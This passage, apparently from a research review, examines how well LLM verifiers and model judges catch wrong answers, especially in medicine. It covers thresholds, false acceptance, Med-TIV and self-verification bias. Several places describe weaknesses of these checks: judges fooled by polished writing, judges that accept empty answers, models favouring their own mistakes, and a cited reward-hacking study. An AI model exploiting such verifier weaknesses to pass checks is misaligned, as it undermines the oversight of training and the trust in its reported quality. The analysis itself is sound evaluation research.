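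The training questions already included health and law, so these tests gave the verifiers a new exam more than a new field. The tests also measured only how well the verifiers chose among 16 answers, so they don't provide a false acceptance rate for medicine or law.

Lee and colleagues trained each kind of verifier on a single MMLU-Pro field, such as health, and tested it on that field. Both discriminative verifiers did much worse than the same kinds trained on all 14 fields, and the outcome verifier's performance fell slightly more. The generative verifiers did only a little worse, and in some fields they improved.

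This doesn't prove that law questions help a verifier judge medicine. Health supplied only 7,202 of the 84,098 training chains, so a verifier trained only on health also had about a twelfth as much data. A fair comparison would use the same number of chains for both. Lee and colleagues think the generative verifiers need fewer examples because they draw on knowledge already in the underlying model, and this is plausible. For a developer with a few thousand medical examples, the results favour a generative verifier and give no general reason to leave out training data from other fields.

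### Why step scores go wrong in long chains

Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the process verifiers' trouble outside mathematics. Suppose a chain is correct only if every step is correct. The probability that the chain is correct is then the product of the step probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A process verifier gets each term slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate. If Δ is the total error in the logarithm and *T* the number of steps, then

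E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2*k*ρ)*T*

Here σ² is the average variance of the error at one step. The term 2*k*ρ allows for the errors of nearby steps, which may partly cancel. In this term, *k* is the largest number of steps apart two errors can be and still be related, and ρ is a limit on how strongly they cancel. If σ² is larger than 2*k*ρ, the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the length of the chain.

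If σ² = 0.04 and the errors don't cancel, the chain's probability is typically off by a factor of at least about 1.6 after five steps and 2.4 after twenty. A generative process verifier adds another source of error at each step, because its written critique varies between attempts.

For outcome verifiers, Lee and colleagues derive a limit on the error that doesn't depend on the length of the chain. But they assume that the variance of the error stays bounded however long the chain is, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Long arguments may well be harder to judge as a whole too. The experiments are better evidence. As chains got longer, the process verifiers' F1 scores fell considerably more than the outcome verifiers' did.

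Long chains also give a model more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. In ProcessBench, the mathematical test set, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Process verifiers did particularly badly on these solutions because they are trained to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong. They did even worse when built on a larger model, while outcome verifiers improved.

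Some of those rejections may be justified, because a model can reach the right answer by luck rather than by correcting its mistake. Lee and colleagues scored these chains by the final answer alone, so they counted every rejection as an error.

### Noise in machine-made step labels

Having experts label reasoning steps costs more in medicine and law than in mathematics, so Lee and colleagues used labels from Llama-3.1-70B. To test the effect of wrong labels, they randomly flipped some of the human labels in a mathematical training set. The discriminative process verifier was highly sensitive to these errors, while the generative one was less so.

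The labels for the 14 fields may also be biased toward marking correct steps as bad. The labelling prompt, which comes from earlier work, tells the model to mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, such as consulting obscure references. Many true statements in medicine and law are that hard to check. A verifier trained on such labels could learn to reject sound specialist reasoning, which is worse than random noise because it doesn't average out.

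However, when Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the steps, the discriminative process verifier's accuracy in choosing among 16 answers rose by only one point, even though Gemini replaced about 60% of the labels. Either noisy labels explain little of the verifier's weakness or Gemini's labels were noisy as well.

The generative process verifier had a different problem with its training data. Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the example critiques, and Lee and colleagues kept only those that agreed with the existing labels. An outcome critique had to match only one label, but a process critique had to match at every step up to the first mistake, so long chains rarely passed. In law, 23% of chains passed the filter for the process verifier and 52% for the outcome verifier; in health, 28% and 41% did. The process verifier was therefore trained on shorter chains than it was tested on.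 But loosening the filter raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

### What a fixed threshold hides

Lee and colleagues also counted any score above 0.5 as an acceptance and calculated F1. Across the 14 fields, the outcome verifiers had higher F1 scores than the process verifiers, although on mathematics the discriminative process verifier had done better than the discriminative outcome verifier. This seems to conflict with the table above, in which the two discriminative verifiers choose answers equally well.

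The two results can both be right because choosing the best of 16 answers uses only the order of the scores, while F1 at a threshold of 0.5 also depends on how high they are. If one verifier's scores were all half of another's, both would choose the same answers, but the first would reject everything at that threshold. A chain's lowest step score also tends to fall as the chain gets longer, which pushes sound long chains below 0.5. Much of the F1 gap may therefore come from a threshold that is too high, and lowering it could remove the gap.

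Another possible explanation is that a process verifier ranks the answers to each question well but gives scores that aren't comparable across questions. Choosing among 16 answers only compares scores within one question, while a threshold has to work across all of them. Curves of false acceptance against false rejection for each field would show which explanation is right.

F1 also changes with the share of answers that are correct. If correct answers are the positive class, a verifier that accepts everything has an F1 of 67% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, about half of which are correct, and 79% on Llama-3.1-70B's, 66% of which are correct.

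A verifier's false acceptance rate may change in a new field because its scores have shifted relative to the threshold or because its discrimination has fallen. The verifier may also be unchanged while the candidate answers differ, with more wrong answers among them or wrong answers that are harder to spot. These causes can occur together. For example, training on medical steps changed both the threshold and the discrimination of the MedPRMBench verifier on mathematics.

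### When the threshold moves

Gupta and Joshi report how the same weak model judge performed in two fields, using measurements from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The judge decided whether answers met the criteria of a marking scheme, and a panel of frontier models supplied the reference verdicts. The last two columns contain values calculated with the signal detection formulas given earlier.

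| Field | False acceptance | False rejection | *d′* (discrimination) | *c* (criterion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 2.76 | −0.11 |
| Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 2.55 | −0.43 |

Wrong answers are accepted nearly twice as often in science as in medicine, but the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changes. Most of the difference comes from a more lenient threshold for accepting answers in science. The evidence suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the answers and marking schemes also differed between the fields and the formulas assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

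Different types of verifier also start with different thresholds for accepting an answer, and model judges usually accept more readily. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some model judges can also be led to accept empty answers.

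Gupta and Joshi's counterexample is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its two error rates add up to 41%, compared with 50% for the model verifier on MATH-500, so the two differ much more in the kind of mistake they make than in the total. But the wrong answers in the AceMath test were artificially corrupted, and AceMath-7B-RM may accept more wrong answers when the mistakes are natural.

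Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier errs by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. Code tests written by a language model mostly err by rejecting correct programs, while rules that check only a stand-in for the real goal tend to accept wrong answers. A developer who replaces one verifier with another in a new field should therefore expect to reset the threshold, using labelled answers from that field.

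### When discrimination falls

In 2024, the usual worry about training a verifier was that it would learn to do well only on one test. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined four open models that other teams had trained to judge answers. One of them, JudgeLM, chose the better of two answers 82.4% of the time on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. On the test set of another judge, PandaLM, it was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4.

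The judges did far worse on pairs in which the wrong answer was better written. They chose the correct answer between 16.5% and 46.8% of the time, depending on the judge and the test, while random guessing would get 50%. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Choosing between two answers doesn't require a threshold for accepting either, so a shift in leniency can't explain these failures. A judge that prefers polished writing to correctness would be especially risky in medicine, where language models' wrong answers often read well.

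Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, an older language model, to output only a label. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, almost as high as JudgeLM, but did much worse than JudgeLM on one of the other test sets. Changing the instructions made little difference to the trained judges. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J, another of the four, to check specifically for factual errors, it did no better than with its usual prompt.

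Those judges used models now several generations old, but their successors have a similar weakness. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight specialised judges with general models on four benchmarks. On three benchmarks, none of the eight matched DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model. On the fourth, three judges beat it by less than a point.

Qian and colleagues' own judge, built on the newer Qwen3-14B, beat all of these models. Further training on a few hundred labelled examples related to each benchmark added 1.1 to 3.5 points. This suggests that adapting a judge no longer needs much data, and that training doesn't inevitably make a judge narrow. But the comparison before and after adaptation doesn't show whether a gain on one benchmark lowers accuracy on another, and none of the benchmarks is specifically medical.

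The same unevenness appears in verifiers that are given the answer key. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, tested the small verifier that the General-Reasoner team had trained to match answers across subjects. They took 50 questions from a general collection and 50 from a mathematical one, sampled eight answers to each, and had people mark them.

| Verifier | Area under the ROC curve, general questions | Area, mathematics |
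|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Trained general verifier | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The trained verifier was better than the rule on general questions and slightly worse on mathematics. Yu and colleagues blame its training, which they say needs a lot of data for each task and generalises poorly. But they didn't test the model before training, so they can't separate the effect of training from the limits of a small model. With 50 questions per subject, the gap of 0.03 in mathematics could also be chance. If a checker returns only yes or no, the area under its ROC curve equals its balanced accuracy, so the area reflects the checker's threshold as well as its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

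The trained verifier's poor performance on general questions is more surprising, because those questions came from a collection its own developers had released. Yu and colleagues instead measured the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the reference answer when given the candidate's reasoning. Even with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this method separated correct answers from wrong ones better than the trained verifier in both subjects.

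*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that discrimination can fall within medicine. It tests probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state. These probes used the state of Gemma-3-4B after it had processed a question but before it wrote anything, and predicted whether its answer would be wrong. They had no candidate answer to examine, so they aren't verifiers in the usual sense, but they also have to recognise errors in unfamiliar material.

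Jafar and colleagues trained a probe on each of nine sets of medical questions, which included licensing exams, public health pages and patient forums. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.624 on new questions from the same set and 0.558 on the other eight sets, where 0.5 is chance. One probe scored 0.378 on another set, so it tended to rank correct answers as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. Transfer between medical questions and reading comprehension was about chance, averaging 0.500 in one direction and 0.489 in the other.

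One reason may be that a feature associated with wrong answers in one dataset can be associated with correct answers in another. Jafar and colleagues used one method to select the 250 most useful features of the model's internal state, and only 10.7% of them pointed in the same direction in all eight training sets. Training on eight sets together raised the average score on the ninth to 0.627, about as good as training on the ninth set itself. Using 250 features instead of all 2,560 raised it further, to 0.689, but 250 features picked at random reached 0.678. Most of that gain therefore came from using a simpler probe.

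Even the best of these results is weak evidence. An automated grader supplied the labels, and three of the patient-forum sets had only eight to ten errors in the test questions, so the result for each of those sets is very uncertain. Still, the drop between sets of medical questions suggests that medicine should not be treated as a single field, because a verifier tested on licensing exams may do much worse on patients' own questions.

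### When the candidates change

The base error rate varies widely across the same nine sets. By the automated grader's count, Gemma answered 6.2% of questions wrongly in two sets and 71.5% in another. A verifier that accepted 30% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones in every set would have a selective error of about 2% in the first two and 46% in the other.

Wrong answers also become harder to recognise when a stronger model writes them. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to verify mathematical solutions and changed only the model that wrote them. The verifier rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi repeat these figures in their survey as evidence that a verifier's errors change with the model it checks.

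Harder questions don't explain the fall, because Zhou and colleagues used the same problems for every model. They included only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and sampled one wrong solution per model for each problem. The pattern also held outside mathematics, with nearly all of the 15 verifiers they tried, and when the verifiers could reason at length before answering.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or never giving an answer. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The researchers used another model to look for obvious mistakes in 98,782 wrong solutions and found fewer in those from stronger models. In medicine, the equivalent might be a chain of reasoning that settles on the wrong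 drug early and then describes its effects correctly, much like the bladder cancer case.

Suppose that someone sees only the accepted answers, that the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from both models, and that the weaker model is wrong 40% of the time and the stronger one 15%.

| Answering model | Wrong before checking | False acceptance | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
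| Weaker | 40% | 32% | 18% |
| Stronger | 15% | 83% | 13% |

The stronger model's accepted answers are still more reliable, but almost entirely because that model writes more correct answers to begin with. The verifier cuts the weaker model's error rate by more than half and barely changes the stronger one's. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their discriminative outcome verifier improved on choosing the most common answer by 7.4 points when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, and by 0.1 points when Llama-3.1-70B did.

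Harder questions, by contrast, mainly increase false rejections. GPT-4o rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same study. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that gets a hard problem wrong will reject a correct solution. A clinic that gave a stronger model harder cases might therefore see both error rates rise.

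Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the answering models improved. On the strongest models' answers, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about ten points. Both are older than the models now in use, and newer verifiers may catch more mistakes. But answering models have improved too, so a measured false acceptance rate, or a statistical guarantee based on one, can go out of date when a developer upgrades the answering model. Measuring the rate again requires mistakes from the new model, which are harder to collect if it makes fewer of them.

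## Choosing the best answer is not the same as rejecting a wrong one: Med-TIV

Med-TIV is the verifier that caught the mistake in the bladder cancer question. Zhang and colleagues released it in January 2026 and reported accuracy gains of 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on MedXpertQA, a much harder set of medical questions. Those gains come from using Med-TIV to choose among several answers to the same question, so they don't show how often it accepts a wrong answer.

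### How Med-TIV checks and learns

Med-TIV reads a question and a complete chain of reasoning, then writes an analysis. When it needs a fact while writing, it issues a search query and receives the three closest matches from about 24 million passages in medical textbooks and research paper abstracts. It can search any number of times before it accepts or rejects the chain. Med-PRM works from a fixed set of passages, so it can't look up a fact it turns out to need partway through.

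Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the better-rewarded attempts become more likely. They took reasoning chains from Med-PRM's training set and ran two rounds of 20,000 chains each, half labelled correct and half incorrect. They ignored the labels on individual steps. Each attempt at judging a chain earned the reward

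*R* = *R*c × *R*f

*R*c is 1 if the verdict matches the chain's label and 0 if it doesn't. *R*f is 1 if the output follows the required format, 0.25 if it gives too many answers, and 0 if it breaks the format in other ways. Accepting a wrong chain therefore lowers the reward by the same amount as rejecting a correct one.

The model learns from the difference between an attempt's reward and the average for all attempts at the same chain. If six of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that chain. Zhang and colleagues dropped such chains and drew replacements. This saves computing time, but the dropped cases include wrong answers that the model accepts on every attempt, which may be the most dangerous in a clinic.

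It is also unclear how the labels were made. Zhang and colleagues describe them as human-annotated, but the only human marking that Yun and colleagues describe covers 180 steps. The labels probably record only whether the final answer matched the exam key. If so, Med-TIV was rewarded for accepting correct answers with faulty reasoning, even though it was prompted to reject any chain that contains an error. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that tolerating faulty reasoning in this way inflates best-of-N results, which count only final answers.

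### The gains in points

For each exam question, a separate model (the generator) writes up to 32 reasoning chains. Med-TIV judges each chain, and the system discards the ones Med-TIV rejects, then chooses the most common answer among the rest. The table shows MedQA accuracy for three generators, of which AlphaMed-7B is a medical model and the other two are general models.

| Generator | One answer | Plain majority vote | Highest Med-TIV score | Vote among accepted chains | Gain over plain vote |
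|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.96% | 66.38% | 72.35% | 75.26% | 8.88 points |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.01% | 74.23% | 75.02% | 75.65% | 1.42 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.21% | 75.26% | 75.57% | 75.96% | 0.70 points |

The headline gain of 23.5% is relative. Accuracy rises from 60.96% to 75.26%, or 14.30 points, and plain voting with no verifier accounts for 5.42 of them. With the 32-billion-parameter generator, Med-TIV adds 0.70 points to plain voting, or about nine of the test's 1,273 questions, which could easily be chance. The 32.0% gain on MedXpertQA is also relative. Accuracy there rises from 12.15% to 16.04%, so the system still gets 84% of the questions wrong.

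Med-TIV chooses answers better than earlier medical verifiers. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator and the same collection of texts to search, Med-PRM reached 69.99% on MedQA using 32 chains per question, while Med-TIV reached 72.1% using four. Zhang and colleagues call this an eightfold reduction in computation, but they count only the generator's share. Med-TIV also writes an analysis of every chain and may run several searches, which they leave out.

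Search accounts for little of the improvement. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B's answers, adding search raised accuracy from 69.60%, for a version of Med-TIV trained without it, to 70.54%. With AlphaMed's answers, search raised accuracy from 76.12% to 77.14%. Gains of about one point are weak support for Zhang and colleagues' claim that search is essential for questions that depend heavily on medical knowledge. The final accuracies also differ from those in the table, one lower and one higher, so the two experiments probably used different settings.

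The effect of training is harder to isolate. Zhang and colleagues credit training with the 8.64-point gain, from 60.96% to 69.60%, but the lower figure is for a single unchecked answer, so part of the gain may come from voting. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B might also have made a useful verifier, but they didn't test one.

### Why good choices don't establish reliable rejection

Neither the paper nor its appendices give a false acceptance rate, a false rejection rate or an area under the ROC curve. Zhang and colleagues could have calculated all three, because they had about 40,000 verdicts per generator (32 chains for each of 1,273 questions) and an answer key to check them against.

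The accuracy figures can't stand in for those rates. Suppose a verifier gives these scores to the answers to two questions:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second question | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Picking the higher score gives the right answer both times. But a clinic that wants to reject wrong answers needs one threshold for both questions. Any threshold low enough to accept the right answer to the first question, at 0.4, also accepts the wrong answer to the second, at 0.8. A threshold above 0.8 rejects both wrong answers but also rejects the right answer to the first question.

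Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use the term "within-question discrimination" for the ability to choose the best answer. They take every pair of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and count how often the right one scores higher. In the example above, it does so 100% of the time. The area under the ROC curve also compares answers to different questions. In the example, this area is 75%, because the right answer at 0.4 scores below the wrong answer at 0.8.

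A verifier's scores can also be good for rejecting wrong answers but useless for choosing the best one. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. Every answer to an easy question scores 0.95, and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05. All answers to the same question tie, so the scores can't help choose between them. Yet if there are equally many easy and hard questions, a threshold of 0.5 accepts 95% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones.

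Real scores show the same split. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four ways for a model to rate its own answers, mostly to mathematics and reasoning questions. The method whose ratings best matched the model's actual accuracy was the least useful for weighting votes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 198 graduate-level science questions and measured how strongly the model favoured the option it chose. Across all questions, 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones passed a high confidence threshold. Among answers to the same question, the difference disappeared (−1.4 points, 95% confidence interval −5.0 to 2.2). Both studies used a model's confidence in its own answers, so the size of the split may differ for a trained verifier. But the MedPRMBench verifier caught planted errors well and chose answers poorly, which suggests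 that the problem isn't limited to self-ratings.

False acceptances are even harder to detect after voting. Suppose a generator writes 30 chains, of which 20 reach the same wrong answer and 10 reach the right one. A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong chains and 90% of right ones leaves six votes for the wrong answer and nine for the right one. The right answer wins, although 40% of the accepted chains are wrong. It would also win, by three votes to two, with a much stricter verifier that accepted 10% of wrong chains and 30% of right ones. Accuracy after voting therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the two acceptance rates and is a poor measure of either one.

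In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove that false acceptance does limit a simpler system, in which the verifier only accepts or rejects each answer and the system picks any accepted one. Even if the verifier accepts every right answer, accuracy can't rise above 1 minus the selective error, however many answers the generator writes. With 61% of answers right and a false acceptance rate of 30%, the ceiling is 84%. False rejections alone impose no such ceiling, since the system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts something. Voting among accepted answers can exceed the ceiling, as the results with 30 chains show. Voting is therefore a better way to answer questions, but the resulting accuracy is a worse guide to false acceptance.

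Med-TIV's results show that it accepts some wrong chains. Wrong answers won the vote on about a quarter of MedQA questions with each generator. Each time, the verifier had either accepted at least one chain that led to the wrong answer or rejected all 32. The voting formula does not cover the case where the verifier rejects every chain, though that is when a clinic would most want the system to withhold its answer.

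Sampling more answers can also make false acceptance more likely. If all 32 answers are wrong and the verifier has an independent 5% chance of accepting each, it has an 81% chance of accepting at least one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found this effect in a small experiment in which a model had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the chosen text improved, but the number of unacceptable texts that the verifier approved rose from 104 to 210 in 1,000 prompts. Splitting the 32 samples into two batches and raising the threshold as the number of samples grew cut this to 63, with very little loss of average quality. The same statistical problem applies in medicine, where a threshold tested on single answers is too low for the best of 32.

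### What balanced training labels do to the threshold

Half of Med-TIV's training chains were wrong. This balance is useful because a verifier trained mostly on correct examples can do well in training by accepting nearly everything. In PRM800K, a widely used mathematical training set, 73.1% of the steps are correct, according to Agrawal and colleagues. They blame this kind of imbalance for the leniency of verifiers such as Qwen-PRM-7B, which accepts 95.4% of correct steps but rejects only 30.7% of wrong ones. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because GenPRM-7B, another verifier in their comparison, rejects 73.9% of wrong steps and accepts only 52.3% of correct ones.

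Balanced training also makes a verifier's scores too low in settings where most answers are correct. If the scores are accurate probabilities on balanced data, an answer that scores 0.5 there has even odds of being correct. Where 90% of answers are correct, the odds are nine times higher, so the same score means a 90% chance of being correct. Rho and Lee give the general form of this correction and advise against rebalancing the data, because rebalancing changes what the score means.

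A developer who sees the verifier rejecting many good answers may lower the threshold to maximise plain accuracy. The first verifier from the earlier signal detection example (*d′* = 1.5) shows the effect when 10% of answers are wrong.

| Threshold | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, best for balanced data | 23% | 23% | 77% | 3.2% |
| −0.71, best for plain accuracy | 76% | 1% | 91% | 7.9% |

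Moving away from the balanced threshold raises accuracy by 14 points, but the verifier then accepts more than three times as many wrong answers. At the balanced threshold, about 73% of the answers it rejects are correct, so clinicians may start to ignore its warnings. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection, and training on equal numbers of each label doesn't determine that.

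The correction may not work for Med-TIV. Med-TIV's reward depends only on the verdict, so training does not push its score to be an accurate probability. This is another reason to reset the threshold using labelled answers from the new setting.

The labels are also balanced only across the whole training set, not within each question. For each question, Yun and colleagues capped the number of correct chains at the number of wrong ones or at two, whichever was higher. A question that the model always got right could therefore supply two correct chains and no wrong ones, while a very hard question could supply many wrong chains and few correct ones. A verifier trained on these data could earn rewards by recognising hard questions and rejecting every answer to them. This would help it reject wrong answers on average, but it would also reject correct answers to hard questions, where a clinician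 may need them most.

### When the searched texts don't contain the answer

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may lack recent findings, information on rare diseases and regional guidelines. When a search finds nothing useful, Med-TIV must still accept or reject the chain, so it relies on what it learned in training. Outdated texts could be worse, because they might support a wrong answer and lead the verifier to accept it with more confidence.

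In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) gave their verifiers a third choice, "unknown". GPT-5.5 judged each option of 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions separately. Whenever it answered "unknown", the system looked up the option in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms, and had the model judge the question's options again. The share of options it judged correctly rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, and the share of questions it got right from 82.9% to 92.5%. The figures for options make the verifier look better than it is, since rejecting every option would score about 75%.

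Of the 95 options that prompted a search, the verifier still misjudged 31. For 30 of those, the search had found a definition that looked relevant. Some of the 31 errors involved treatment decisions that depend on clinical guidelines, which SNOMED CT doesn't contain, so a search can find a relevant definition without finding the fact the verifier needs.

The second prompt also showed the model all the options together and told it that exactly one was correct, which changed the task from rejecting wrong answers to choosing the right one. This may explain part of the gain, although judging again without the definitions improved accuracy by only 0.2 points in a test on 100 questions.

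Med-TIV gained only one point from searching, but better-matched texts may help more. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) describes GLEAN, which compares each step of a diagnosis with clinical guidelines and converts the ratings into a probability that the diagnosis is right. The underlying model's ratings clearly separated correct cases from incorrect ones when it had the guidelines, but didn't significantly separate them without the guidelines. On hospital records for three diseases, the full system's area under the ROC curve was above 0.94, and choosing the highest-scoring diagnosis raised accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%. GLEAN's scores are therefore useful for comparing different patients as well as for choosing a diagnosis for one patient. A clinic would still need to know the false acceptance rate at the threshold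 it planned to use.

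## Models that check their own answers about medical images

The easiest verifier to set up is the model that wrote the answer. A developer opens a new conversation, shows the model the question and its own answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. Jin and colleagues tested how well this works for questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether a tissue slide contains a tumour. They published their results in May 2026 and revised the paper heavily in November.

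The revised version covers six vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal are general models. MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B had further training on medical material. Each model answered questions from five public collections, which gives 30 combinations of model and collection. It then judged its own answers without seeing the answer key. Another language model used the key to mark the answers.

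The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, and false acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations. They also accepted about 81% of their correct answers, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only about 1.1 (0.81/0.71). If 60% of a model's answers were wrong before checking, about 57% of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

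False acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. Jin and colleagues don't attribute this gap to the medical content, which is sensible because the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty, wording and answer format. Difficulty alone probably explains only part of the gap. In the May version, a 10-point rise in the share of wrong answers was associated with a rise of about 2 points in false acceptance. At that rate, a 30-point difference in the share of wrong answers would correspond to a difference of only about 7 points in false acceptance.

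### Medical and general models compared

The appendix gives each model's average false acceptance rate and balanced accuracy over the five collections. The other two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal (general) | 46.4% | 36% | 58.8% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 56.5% | 30% | 56.9% | 0.37 |
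| Gemma-4-E4B (general) | 86.9% | 7% | 53.2% | 0.38 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 66.8% | 20% | 56.7% | 0.42 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 77.4% | 17% | 52.9% | 0.21 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 91.9% | 3% | 52.7% | 0.52 |

The medical models accepted 79% of their wrong answers on average, and the general ones 63%. The medical models also rejected fewer correct answers (13% against 24%), and the average *d′* was almost the same for both groups (0.38 and 0.40). The medical models were therefore more lenient but hardly any worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which all six models did very poorly.

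These results do not show that medical training makes a model lenient, because the comparison, like the MedPRMBench tests, leaves out the models that the medical ones were built from. Lingshu and MedGemma come from older generations of Qwen and Gemma than the general models in the table, and Phi-4 has no medical counterpart. The models also range from about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each was trained differently. Each group has only three models, and the spread among the general ones alone (46% to 87%) is much wider than the gap between the groups.

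A closer comparison in the May version gives the opposite result. Jin and colleagues had a medical model judge a general model's answers, instead of having the general model judge its own. The two models were the same size and from related families. On questions about disease classification and questions asking which of several conditions fits best, false acceptance fell by about 40 percentage points when MedGemma replaced Gemma, and by about 20 when Lingshu replaced Qwen. The rate stayed above 50% for every type of question in both pairs.

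That experiment changed two things, because the new verifier had medical training and also wasn't judging its own answers. The second change alone lowered false acceptance by roughly 12 to 20 points when Jin and colleagues averaged over many kinds of verifier. Medical training may also have helped on the diagnostic questions, where the drop with MedGemma was about twice that size, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed.

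### How models treat their own mistakes

In May, Jin and colleagues reported that the odds of a verifier making a mistake were 57 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This figure is weak evidence on whether a model fails to notice its own errors, because any verifier that accepts nearly everything makes most of its mistakes on wrong answers.

The revised test is much better. It uses only wrong answers, and all six models judged all 20,394 of them without being told which model had written each one. The statistical analysis adjusts for differences in how lenient the verifiers are and how convincing each model's mistakes are, leaving only a model's extra tendency to accept a mistake because it is its own.

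All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they had written it themselves. The odds of accepting it were between 2.32 times higher (Lingshu) and 8.53 times higher (MedGemma). A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' mistakes would accept 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% at a ratio of 8.53.

Jin and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to accept their own answers, right or wrong, by having the six models judge 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. A good part of the effect is therefore a general tendency to accept their own answers.

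The difference of 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) is the evidence for a cause specific to errors, such as a knowledge gap that affects both the answer and the check. It depends heavily on Gemma-4, where the difference was 26 points. The other five models average about 3 points, and two of them show a small difference in the opposite direction. The cause of this well-established preference is therefore still uncertain.

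Larger models also have trouble catching their own mistakes, at least in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check each step of solutions to very hard problems. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct, regardless of which model had written it.

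Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied the same question on a larger scale, using 37 language models and nine sets of text questions. Models that were better at answering were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or from their own family (such as one Qwen3 model checking another), but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Verifiers also accepted wrong answers more often when the solutions they tended to write were similar to those of the answering model.

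A developer who can afford a second model should therefore probably choose one from another family, but even that model may make the same mistakes as the first. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

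A second model may also be mainly stricter. In the May version of the medical study, switching to a second model lowered the overall share of wrong verdicts by only 2 to 5 points, far less than it lowered false acceptance. Much of that difference is probably because the second model rejected correct answers more often.

### Looking again and answering again

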